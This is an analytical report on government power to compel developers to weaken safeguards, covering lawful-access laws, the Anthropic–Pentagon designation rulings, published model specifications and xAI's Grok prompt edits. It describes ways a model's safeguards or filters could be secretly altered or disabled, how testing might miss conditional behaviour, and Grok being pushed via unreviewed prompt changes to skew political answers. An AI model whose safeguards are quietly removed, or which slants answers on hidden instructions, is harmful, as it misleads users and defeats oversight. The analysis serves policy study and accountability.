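The law's main safeguard is a ban on making a company build a "systemic weakness" or leave one unrepaired. A systemic weakness is one that affects a whole class of technology. The definition excludes weaknesses introduced selectively into devices or services connected with a particular person, but a further rule forbids even these if they are likely to endanger other people's information.

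The limit thus protects the general public against a weaker product but leaves room for a targeted change. An outside auditor would want roughly the opposite, because a change for everyone is easier to find by testing. The ban also applies only to electronic protection, such as encryption and passwords, which may not include a filter that stops an AI model from giving dangerous answers.

Nobody has publicly identified a company that received an Australian capability notice. The government's yearly figures cover police and similar agencies but not the intelligence services, so even a zero would not prove that the power is unused.

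### Canada's Bill C-22

Canada's government introduced Bill C-22 in March 2026, and the House of Commons passed it in June. Part 2 would require "core providers" of electronic services to have the technical ability to carry out warrants and similar orders. It would also let the public safety minister order a provider to have a particular capability, with the approval of the Intelligence Commissioner, an independent official who reviews national security decisions.

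The Government of Canada (2026) stresses that Part 2 gives the police and the intelligence service no new authority to intercept anything, and is meant to ensure that companies can obey orders that judges may already issue. Ministers also point to annual public reports, the duty to report orders to a national security review agency, and a ban on creating systemic vulnerabilities.

*Lawful Access is back* (2026), a post on a Canadian privacy law blog, warns that the minister could secretly order Apple to build in a way to track every iPhone, iPad and AirTag in real time. Police would still need a judge's permission to track a particular person, but the ability to track anyone with one of these devices would already exist.

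The strength of the bill depends heavily on how it defines systemic vulnerability. OpenMedia, a digital rights group, objected that the government could change the definition by regulation, without a vote in Parliament. Even people who want a lawful-access regime have doubts. *Decrypting Bill C-22, Part I* (Lyn, Reardon and Nesbitt, 2026) argues that Canada needs such a law and has waited too long for one, but the same writers called their third instalment *Decrypting Bill C-22, Part III: Backdoors by Another Name* (2026). *(Un)forced Errors* (Khoo, Robertson and Israel, 2026) recommends withdrawing several parts of the bill.

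A Senate committee tightened the definition in November. *Doubling Down on Metadata* (Geist, 2026) reports that the committee also required the government to be satisfied that each obligation is "necessary and proportionate". On the last day of debate, Senator Yuen Pau Woo proposed barring anyone from using Part 2 to make a company weaken its encryption, but senators defeated the proposal 49 to 13. Tony Dean, who supported the bill, argued that the change would undermine the law and was unnecessary because the bill did not touch end-to-end encryption.

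The Senate then passed the bill on December 3, 2026, by 58 votes to 6. It is not yet law, because the Commons still has to consider the Senate's amendments. Geist (2026) notes in *I Obviously Believe It Can* that the government opposed the "necessary and proportionate" requirement in committee and might try to remove it.

Supporters said the decryption clause requires only what American law already does, because its wording comes from CALEA. Geist replies that CALEA excludes messaging services, which the Canadian bill would cover. The Canadian government has also said that Canada is the only member of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (with the US, the UK, Australia and New Zealand) without a lawful-access law. The Canadian Bar Association calls this only partly true, since Canadian police have long been able to intercept communications and demand customer information. Signal, the encrypted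 messaging service, has told both houses of Parliament that it would leave Canada rather than weaken its product.

### The arguments over access and secrecy

Governments argue that a warrant should work online as it does elsewhere. After the November ruling, a British government spokesperson compared access to iCloud with a judge's power to authorise a search of a criminal's home, parcel or car. The spokesperson told Martin that Apple had assisted investigators for years and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so". The spokesperson added that elected governments and judges, not company boards, should make such decisions.

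This argument has some force, because Apple holds the keys to much of the data of users who don't turn on Advanced Data Protection, and it already hands over such data under warrants. The government says that the notice stops Apple from removing access investigators already had, and that each use of that access needs separate approval.

Security researchers answer that the capability is dangerous no matter who approves its use. FIPR, a British research foundation, explains that once a company can unlock its customers' data, the company's staff become the weakest part of the system. Criminals can threaten or blackmail them, and any other government can send them a legal order. In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders took over the wiretapping functions built into Vodafone Greece's telephone network equipment and listened to about 100 people, including the prime minister. An AI developer that built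 a switch to relax a safeguard on chosen accounts would face the same problem, because a second government could order it to use the switch.

FIPR also argues that investigators have other methods, such as informants, financial records and hacking a suspect's own device. It cites Operation Venetic, in which police read messages from EncroChat, an encrypted phone network popular with criminals. Hacking has a drawback, since it relies on flaws that ordinary users would want the manufacturer to fix. But investigators can aim it at people they already suspect, while a company's permanent ability to decrypt affects every customer.

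The separate argument for secrecy is that suspects will avoid services they know the police can read. If a government denied false reports but stayed silent about true ones, its silence would also reveal which were true, so British officials try to "neither confirm nor deny" every report. William Harcourt, a Victorian Home Secretary, similarly argued that publicity would make the power to open letters useless.

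Some people close to British intelligence doubt that this applies to changes in major products. Martin recalls that officials from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, wrote in 2018 that the details of any such scheme would probably come out, and that criminals would not simply switch services once they did. Andrew Dwyer, a lecturer in information security, told Martin that removing encryption from millions of people is unlike a live operation and does not deserve the same protection.

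Dwyer seems right to distinguish naming a suspect, which can ruin an investigation, from admitting that a widely used product has become less secure, which mostly tells customers something they need to know. The distinction is less helpful for a targeted change, because disclosing the order may also reveal its target. The case for secrecy is therefore strongest for targeted changes, which are also the hardest for outsiders to detect on their own.

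### How the known cases came to light

The San Bernardino order was public because the government sought it in open court. Levison closed his company, and judges later unsealed the papers. Sources told reporters about the Yahoo case and the first British notice. Apple then withdrew a feature and filed lawsuits, which kept public attention on the British case until the tribunal confirmed the notice 21 months after the first report.

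In each case, somebody resisted or talked. When a company obeys and its staff keep the secret, there is no lawsuit or news story, so the known cases probably overstate how often companies resist. FIPR thinks other American technology companies may have received British notices and complied, but outsiders can't tell how many.

Official totals do not supply the missing information. An American company that reports receiving "0 to 499" national security letters may have received none or hundreds. A count of orders also does not show how many people each one affects, and a single British notice may have concerned every iCloud user in the world.

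Apple's customers could see when Advanced Data Protection was removed because it had a name and a switch in the settings menu. A safeguard inside an AI service usually has neither, so users might not notice if a developer relaxed it.

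## Could a government force an AI developer to remove safeguards?

In February 2026 the US government told Anthropic to drop two limits on how the military could use its AI model, Claude. Anthropic refused, and the government barred it from defence work. Two federal courts have since issued conflicting rulings on whether the ban was legal.

This is the clearest case so far of a government pressing an AI developer to give up a safeguard, and the court records show what each side feared. The demand was public and mainly about contract terms. There is no public sign that officials secretly ordered Anthropic to retrain Claude.

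No court has decided whether the US government can force a developer to remove a safeguard. The Defense Production Act gives the government a respectable argument for overriding limits in a contract and a weaker one for making a company retrain a model. The government may not need either argument, because as a large customer it can punish a company that refuses.

### The demand for "any lawful use"

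American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025, the Department of War (the Department of Defense's current name for itself) used Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic makes for national security customers and supplies through partner companies. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes this history, most of it undisputed, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

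The public version of Claude relies on training, on monitoring that can sometimes block harmful activity, and on a usage policy that users must accept. Claude Gov has much lighter monitoring. It gives prompts a risk score, which Anthropic cannot see, and it cannot block anything. The department's usage policy was also looser than the public one. It allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

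Those two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not see how the department used the model. The limits had not alarmed the department, which cleared Anthropic to support top-secret projects after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, gave it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every usage limit and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most limits but kept the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, issued a memorandum requiring "any lawful use" language in every department contract for AI services.

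Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also objected to mass surveillance, arguing in part that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law would not rule them out. He offered several times to help the department switch suppliers.

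The department thought a supplier should not decide what the military may lawfully do. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had explained at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in military decisions. Even so, an official could reasonably dislike needing permission from a supplier, even a well-meaning one, in the middle of an operation.

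### The ultimatum and the designations

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. Anthropic's head of policy was there, and the government has not disputed her account of the meeting. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". Then he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would cut it off from federal work and designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage government systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits.

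These threats contradict each other, because the label implies that a product is too dangerous to use, while the Act is for products the country cannot do without. Lin noticed this, as did the law professor Alan Rozenshtein in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026), written before the deadline passed.

Anthropic refused publicly on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced on social media that he was ordering the designation, and that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He did not carry out the threat to use the Defense Production Act.

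On March 3 Hegseth made formal determinations under two laws. One was 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which covers the military's most sensitive computer systems. The other was the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which the administrative law blog Notice & Comment describes as rarely used. Congress assigned challenges under the 2018 law to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

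Negotiations continued anyway. On March 4, two days after signing a memorandum that called the company an unacceptable threat to national security, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Anthropic could fight publicly because it was not under a gag order. It published its refusal, and outsiders supported it in court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports fifteen supporting briefs in the Washington case, from groups that include 149 former judges. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed one in a personal capacity.

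### What the Defense Production Act could require

The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War. Its main power to compel companies is in 50 U.S.C. § 4511(a). This section lets the government move its orders to the front of a company's queue, which officials do regularly, including for software. It also lets the president "require acceptance and performance" of contracts, and allocate goods and services "in such manner, upon such conditions, and to such extent" as he thinks necessary for national defence.

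Only the power over contracts and allocation matters for safeguards, and courts have hardly tested it. Officials used it to ration metals such as copper and aluminium during the Korean War and to redirect vaccines and test kits during the coronavirus pandemic. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US military's highest appeals court, has documented how little presidents have used the allocation power since the Korean War.

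Rozenshtein argues that the legal answer depends on what the government demands. The government could demand the same model without the contract's limits, or it could demand that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove the safety restrictions from the model itself.

If the government only wants the contract limits removed, it can argue that it would be buying the same product, with the same weights and abilities, on different terms. The Act's wording about "conditions" seems to fit this argument well. Anthropic could answer that its usage limits are part of what it sells, and that it does not offer Claude to anyone without them. The regulations let a company reject a priority order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its usual terms of sale, but the Commerce Department can override either right. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favors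 the government here.

Forced retraining looks much more like a demand for a new product, since it would produce weights that do not yet exist. Some federal agencies believe that the Act lets them make companies accept contracts for things they do not normally make. Baker disagrees, because Congress would have had to say so clearly. The Supreme Court has also grown sceptical of officials who claim sweeping powers under vague laws, and Rozenshtein notes that it recently struck down the core of the Trump administration's emergency tariffs on this basis. The government does have one good textual argument, which is that the Act defines "services" to include developing a critical technology item, and retraining a model might count.

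The government would have a stronger legal position under the Defense Production Act than the FBI had in the iPhone cases. Congress wrote that act to compel companies, whereas the FBI relied on a law that only fills gaps in courts' powers. Judges might still be reluctant to force a company to build something that conflicts with its own product.

Rozenshtein does not discuss a middle case, in which the government could ask a developer to rewrite a system prompt or switch off a filter but leave the weights alone. This would cost far less than retraining. It would also be easier to present as the same product on different terms, although a filter, unlike a contract clause, is a working part of the product. For a safeguard outside the weights, such an order could achieve as much as retraining.

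Retraining also raises a free speech question. If choosing how to train a model is an editorial decision, like choosing what to print in a newspaper, an order to remove its safety restrictions would make the company express values it rejects. The Supreme Court recognised in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression. Several justices doubted how far that principle goes, and Rozenshtein considers its application to AI training unsettled.

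Apple made a similar argument in 2016, and the Justice Department replied that the public would never see the code it wanted Apple to write. That reply is weaker for a chatbot, whose answers the public reads, than for a model on a classified military network, where only the government that issued the order would see the answers.

Disobeying an order under the Act is a crime, so a company that received one would probably obey under protest and ask a judge to suspend it within days. But the threat can work without an order. Rozenshtein wrote that Hegseth "doesn't need to win in court" if the threat is credible enough to change what companies do. By then other leading developers had reportedly accepted the department's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work too. Rozenshtein later filed a brief on Anthropic's side, though his article treats the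 government's arguments fairly.

Congress also has to renew the Act regularly. The extension in force in February ran only through September 2026, so a new order after that would require another extension.

### Who could alter the "black box"

The department was the customer in this case, and it had its own fear that the developer would alter the model without telling it.

Michael set out this fear in a four-page March 2 memorandum, the only risk analysis behind the § 3252 designation. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if it felt somebody had crossed its limits. The department would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden biases or backdoors.

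An Anthropic executive had asked a military contractor about its use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, and Michael wrote that the question made officials doubt whether the software would keep working. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the appeals court's opinion at length, links the operation to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Before the designation, Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

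Lin found no support for the idea that Anthropic could interfere during an operation. Once Claude is running on the department's systems, the company cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. It also cannot send out an update as it would for ordinary software. It has to train a new model, and the department decides whether to install it. Before each new model goes into use, the department and outside cloud companies test it with prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its behaviour with an established baseline and with human responses. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests. The evidence came mainly from Anthropic's executives, but the government did not rebut it.

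The government then changed its argument. On March 17 Michael declared that Anthropic might well shut Claude off before or during an operation, but a week later he wrote only about the risk in new versions. Government lawyers eventually told Lin that the department's "true concern" was that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance", rather than real-time access. Lawfare, a legal news site, reported a similar worry about undisclosed guardrails in the product from the hearing in California.

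Lin treated the shift as a sign that the security argument was a pretext. She pointed out that the government had offered no evidence that its tests would miss such a change and had not reported finding any tampering. It had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, so Anthropic differed from other developers only in that officials did not trust it.

The D.C. Circuit took the worry about new versions more seriously. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Sharon Swingle, arguing for the government, suggested that the main issue was trust and cited a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). When Anthropic said that it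 had no back door or remote kill switch, the court answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

Both courts had a point. Anthropic could not change a model that the department had already installed, but a military that wants up-to-date AI has to keep accepting new models from some developer. Testers should easily notice if a new version refuses a task the old one performed, but they are less likely to find behaviour that appears only in conditions they never tried. The department's fear therefore had some basis, but it applied equally to any other developer the department might hire.

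Neither side could prove its good faith to the other. Michael asked Anthropic to trust the department to use Claude lawfully, while the department would not trust Anthropic not to alter Claude. But the department could test every version before using it and keep the approved version unchanged. Ordinary users of a hosted model can't do either to find out whether a government has had a safeguard removed.

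### The two rulings

Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on August 27. The D.C. Circuit ruled against the company, two to one, on September 25.

| | California court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| **Law** | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| **Who can pose a risk** | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| **Is bad intent necessary?** | Yes | No |
| **Why the department acted** | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
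| **Lack of advance notice** | Unconstitutional | Justified by urgency; any breach of the 2018 law was harmless |
| **Designation** | Unlawful | Upheld |

Section 3252 is about adversaries who might sabotage a national security system, add harmful functions to it or otherwise undermine it. Lin read this as aimed at covert acts such as hacking. Anthropic had openly refused a contract term and explained why, which she considered unrelated to sabotage. She also found that the department had skipped required steps. For example, nothing showed that it had considered milder measures, such as ending its contracts in the ordinary way.

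On free speech, Lin had to decide whether Anthropic's public statements were a substantial reason for the government's actions. Hegseth had attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his announcement, and Michael had complained in his memorandum of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The two limits had been in place for two years without anyone recording a supply-chain concern, and the punishment came the day after Amodei publicly refused. Lin concluded that the government had wanted to make an example of Anthropic. She added that the government remained free to choose another AI supplier.

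Anthropic's victory protects safeguards only partly, because even under Lin's ruling the department can drop a developer that keeps a limit and hire one without it.

In April, the appeals court declined to suspend the designation while the case went on. It weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called the September decision a victory for Trump and the Pentagon.

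Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, which Rao joined. The 2018 law covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. Katsas did not doubt Anthropic's noble intentions, but Bot Mutiny quotes him as writing that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He also accepted that Hegseth could break with the company entirely instead of examining each contractor's use of Claude.

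The majority agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but it held that the department had acted because the company refused an essential contract term. It also reasoned that earlier notice and a chance to respond would have made no difference, because Anthropic received the department's evidence on March 19 and replied, and Hegseth refused in June to change his mind.

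Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage", and so covers only deliberate subversion and deceit. In her view, the law was not meant for a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits that the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

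The text gives the majority's reading some support, because the 2018 law says "any person" where the older one says "adversary". But that reading could reach well beyond contracts. A developer that trains a model to refuse a task also designs its product to deny a function, and under this reading a good reason is no defence. A future secretary might therefore apply the label to a developer because of a safeguard in the model itself.

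The laws' different wording explains how the courts could reach opposite results on the designations, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. But the wording does not explain why the courts disagreed about the government's reasons for acting. They may have disagreed partly because Lin was also judging Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic, which the government conceded Hegseth had no legal authority to impose.

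Neither ruling is final. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. On November 20, before the court had answered, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would agree to rehear the case, noting that it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal against Lin's judgment.

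### Federal buying rules

The government can also influence safeguards through its purchasing terms for AI. Hegseth's January memorandum gave the department 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. The rule governs what the department may do with a model but does not specify how the model must respond, so a model could still refuse a lawful request because of its training.

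In July 2025 Trump also signed an executive order that deals directly with model behaviour, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It told agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. It called for contract terms to enforce this, and for suppliers that break them to pay for removing the model. Suppliers can meet part of the requirement by disclosing documents such as system prompts, specifications and test results.

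Rules like these are public, so outsiders can criticise them. Outsiders may see less of the resulting models, since a developer's published specification may not cover models it builds only for governments. Before any ultimatum, Claude Gov already had lighter monitoring and a looser usage policy than the public version because Anthropic had agreed to sell it that way.

Governments can have ordinary reasons for wanting safeguards adjusted. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work. Relaxing a safeguard for a public health laboratory may be sensible, but it is technically similar to relaxing one for a worse reason.

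### Lawful-access laws and secret orders

A government that wanted secrecy might instead use lawful-access laws, which can make companies assist with surveillance. Some of these laws are worded broadly enough to cover AI services, although there is no public ruling on whether they do. Britain's definition of a telecommunications service includes helping people to create, manage or store communications sent over a network, which could describe a chatbot that keeps its users' conversations. Australia's law covers anyone who provides an electronic service to users in the country, and Canada's bill also refers to electronic services. CALEA, the American wiretapping law, is much narrower.

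Whether these laws could be used to weaken a safeguard depends on the safeguard. A British technical capability notice has to help the authorities carry out warrants or use similar powers to obtain information. It might require a developer to keep the ability to hand over a suspect's conversations, even if the developer had promised that nobody could read them. It would be poorly suited to ordering a developer to make a model help build a weapon.

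Australia's law leaves more room for such demands. The help it lists includes changing a service's characteristics and substituting one service for another. On its face, that could cover sending a suspect's requests to a different version of a model. An agency would still have to connect the change to a lawful purpose, such as investigating a serious crime.

No secret order to alter an AI model is publicly known, in the United States or elsewhere, but one could exist under a gag order. A demand could also stay secret without a gag order, because developers now do classified work and their staff can go to prison for discussing it. Anthropic was able to refuse Hegseth in a public statement. If a similar demand came up inside a classified project, the company might have to refuse in private, and the public would probably learn of it only from a leak.

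## What can a published behavioural specification reveal?

If a government has a model changed in secret, outsiders can compare the changed model with the behavioural specification its developer published. How much they learn depends on how precise the specification is, which models it covers, and how closely those models followed it before the change.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have each published one.

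| | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution | Microsoft's draft code |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First published** | May 2024 | 2023, rewritten in January 2026 | September 2026 |
| **Models covered** | Those behind OpenAI's products, including its service for businesses | Mainline Claude models on general release | Microsoft's own MAI models |
| **Used in training?** | Yes | Yes | Not when published |
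| **Earlier versions** | Public archive from February 2025 | Dated copy of the January 2026 text | None; revision due around the end of 2026 |

### What the three documents promise

The Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. Root rules rank highest, and nothing in a conversation can override them, including hidden system messages from OpenAI. System rules rank second, and OpenAI can change them with such a message. Instructions from businesses that build on the model rank third, followed by instructions from users and then flexible defaults. In the October 27 version, OpenAI (2025) acknowledges that those businesses "may not be aware of the existence or contents" of its system messages.

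OpenAI promises to tell people who use ChatGPT and its other consumer products when it adapts a model's behaviour in significant ways, whether through system messages or because of local laws, especially when human rights may be at stake. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) also describes a commitment never to use system messages in those products to compromise the model's objectivity on purpose.

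OpenAI's limits on the concentration of power apply to "all deployments", which, as written, includes models for governments. Nobody may use OpenAI's models for persecution or mass surveillance, or to erode participation in civic life.

The Model Spec offers less protection against legal pressure. One of its three stated goals is to protect OpenAI from legal and reputational harm, which disobeying a court order would cause. OpenAI also says customising a consumer product should never override the more important principles, "except as it relates to legal compliance". This rule might therefore allow a change ordered by a government. OpenAI's promise to disclose the change would still apply, but a gag order would forbid disclosure.

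Anthropic wrote its constitution mainly for Claude to read, and relies more on explaining its reasons than on fixed rules. *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) dates the current approach to January 21, 2026. Claude may decline to reveal a confidential system prompt but should not lie about it.

Under the constitution, Claude should refuse to help anyone seize or keep power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. The constitution compares Claude to the soldiers and officials whose cooperation such projects have always needed. Claude is supposed to consider whether the people seeking power are following a fair process, can be held to account, and are acting openly.

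Anthropic also tells Claude to stop helping and become passive if it has strong evidence that somebody has stolen its weights or is training it without authorisation. The same applies if Anthropic's own official processes engage in extreme misconduct. It is unclear whether a state-ordered change would count as either, because authorised staff would carry it out on legal advice. Claude might also have no evidence of the order. Engineers could make the change outside the model by switching off a filter, or they could remove this instruction's effect while retraining the model.

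*Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that Microsoft's draft code is 37 pages long. The code outranks the policies of businesses that deploy the model, and those outrank users' preferences. According to *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026), models must not disguise the record of their actions or hide information from human auditors. That rule applies to the model's conduct, so it would not stop Microsoft's managers from keeping an order secret.

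Microsoft's draft code of conduct concentrates on keeping AI under human control. Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft forbids models from ever resisting correction or shutdown. This is a sensible precaution against a dangerous model, but it gives no protection when the people correcting the model are obeying a bad order. Microsoft also specifies that the hierarchy does not change anyone's legal obligations.

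### How a public promise can expose a silent change

Without a specification, someone who gets a surprising answer can't tell whether the developer intended it. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *On OpenAI's Model Spec* that publishing one lets people check whether a response was intended and whether the company met its own standard. He thought this useful even if the standard was bad.

A specification also gives testers a starting point. OpenAI publishes some test prompts alongside the text, and anyone can send them to a model and compare the replies with the rules. Published rules help employees too, because an engineer whose manager asks for an exception can see at once that something unusual is going on, and may object or leak. At Yahoo, by contrast, the security team reportedly mistook the email scanner for the work of hackers.

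A published specification is more useful if outsiders can compare its versions. OpenAI's archive goes back to the second release, on February 12, 2025. In that version, nothing ranked above the level OpenAI used for its own instructions, a gap that *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* criticised at the time. Anyone who compares the February text with the October one can see that OpenAI had added root rules, which its own system messages cannot override.

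A developer's summary of its changes is less reliable than a comparison of the published texts. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) announced an update on August 18 that clarified rules for teenagers, removed outdated guidance and made "a few other small changes and copy edits". Readers have to compare the two versions to learn what the small changes were.

An archive also needs copies that the developer does not control. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks company documents, saves dated copies of web pages with a hash of each. Between August 19 and 20, it detected a change to OpenAI's page about the safety of GPT-5. Links to other articles had been swapped, but the text on biological risk was the same. A service like this would detect an unannounced edit to a specification just as easily.

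Breaking a published promise can also cost a developer money. Customers may leave, and a false statement about a product may be illegal. ConductAtlas' *Microsoft Responsible AI Principles* notes that consumers can't directly enforce voluntary principles like Microsoft's, but that the US ban on deceptive business practices might apply. The Federal Trade Commission enforces that ban, but its help would be most doubtful if the US government had ordered the developer to break the promise, because the commission is part of that government.

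The promise also gives a developer a better argument in court, because complying in secret would make its public statements lies, and its staff would know.

### Vague clauses, exceptions and rewritten documents

Many clauses are too vague for a breach to be obvious. OpenAI bans mass surveillance without specifying how many people an agency has to watch before the surveillance is "mass". Officials who want a safeguard relaxed could argue that their project falls just short of mass surveillance, and the developer could adopt their reading without changing the text.

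Clauses can also conflict. OpenAI tells its models to do nothing if two root rules clash, but how they should resolve conflicts between lower-level rules depends on context. Anthropic leaves still more to Claude's judgement. This discretion may produce better answers in situations nobody foresaw, but it makes a changed model harder to identify, because two reasonable readers of the constitution could expect different answers to the same request.

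Some rules also depend on the law. OpenAI's root rules require models to avoid behaviour that could break the law, so a government can change what such a rule covers by passing a statute, which at least happens in public.

Specifications often leave out the models most relevant to state coercion. Anthropic does not apply the full constitution to some models it trains for specialised uses, and Claude Gov already ran under looser terms than the public version. Microsoft's behavioural code applies by model rather than by product, so it does not cover another company's model that Microsoft hosts, even if a customer uses that model through a Microsoft product. A government that buys its own version of a model may therefore be able to have a safeguard removed without contradicting anything the developer has published.

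These documents also mostly don't cover the filters and monitoring around a model. OpenAI describes the Model Spec as a guide to the model and "not the entire product". So an order to weaken a filter might breach a different policy, or no published policy.

A government could also order the developer to rewrite the specification. Outsiders would see the new text but perhaps not the reason for it, as when Apple withdrew Advanced Data Protection in Britain without explaining why. Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* begins with how and when Anthropic will amend the document. If developers had to give notice and reasons for every amendment, a sudden, unexplained one would stand out.

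A government that wants secrecy would prefer that the published specification stay unchanged. A gag order can forbid a company to speak, but it is much less clear that an American court could force a company to keep publishing a promise it knows to be false. The same question arises with warrant canaries. A developer might respond to an order by deleting the clause that the order made untrue. Readers would have to watch for the deletion, and they could not be sure what it meant.

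### How closely models follow their specifications

A model will not follow its specification perfectly, even when nobody has tampered with it. OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead, so training may lag behind the text. Training can also accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and it can't cover every situation that users create. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* contains a similar warning and a promise to be open about the differences, for example in the system cards for its models.

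*Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) gave OpenAI's first results on how well its models follow the Model Spec. In March 2026 OpenAI released a larger set of tests, Model Spec Evals, which covers as many of the document's statements as possible, with a few scenarios for each. OpenAI concludes that its models have improved broadly over time, though it attributes a small part of the improvement to judging older models by newer rules, some of which did not exist when it trained them.

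Outside researchers have also tried to measure the gap between specifications and model behaviour. In 2025 Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues built SpecEval, an automated audit that breaks a developer's specification into separate statements, writes prompts to test each one and uses the developer's own models to judge the answers. This is a fairly low bar, since a developer's models should at least pass when its own models are the judges. The researchers tested 16 models from six developers on more than 100 statements and found compliance gaps of up to 20 percent.

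The same year, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues looked for weak points in the specifications themselves. They generated more than 300,000 requests that forced a model to choose between two values, such as fairness and a business's profits, and sent them to 12 leading models. The models disagreed significantly on more than 70,000 of the requests. The researchers then checked five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. Frequent violations were 5 to 13 times as common on the requests where models disagreed most. Many of those requests exposed contradictory or ambiguous rules. The AI systems that judged compliance also often disagreed with each other.

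Newer models have replaced the ones in both studies, so the exact figures are out of date. The tests also targeted difficult cases, so they don't measure how often a model breaks its rules in ordinary use. The figures still show why a breach is weak evidence of tampering. Training errors sometimes lead a model to help with requests it should refuse, so a developer under a gag order can let people assume that a breach caused by tampering is another such error.

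A breach of a clause is more informative when the model usually follows that clause. Suppose the normal version wrongly accepts 5% of a certain kind of request. Three acceptances in a row would then happen by chance about once in 8,000 attempts, provided the errors are independent. Errors often aren't independent, because a wording that gets past a model once will probably work again. A developer could publish the model's error rate for each clause so that outsiders would know what to expect.

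### Grok's prompts and its owner's views

The best public test of what disclosure can catch concerns a company's own conduct, and nobody has shown that a government was involved. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the chatbot Grok, which also replies to posts on Musk's social network, X.

In February 2025, users discovered that Grok's system prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or President Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had added the instruction without approval, and the company removed it.

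On May 14 Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball and other unrelated subjects. xAI announced the next day that someone had bypassed its review process at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time and changed the prompt to make Grok give a particular answer on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, add checks to stop employees from changing a prompt without review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

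xAI had not started publishing its prompts at the time of either change, so publication could not have exposed them. Users caught the first by getting Grok to reveal its instructions. The second was obvious because Grok brought up South Africa with people who had asked about something else. A more careful change that affected only questions about South Africa might have lasted much longer.

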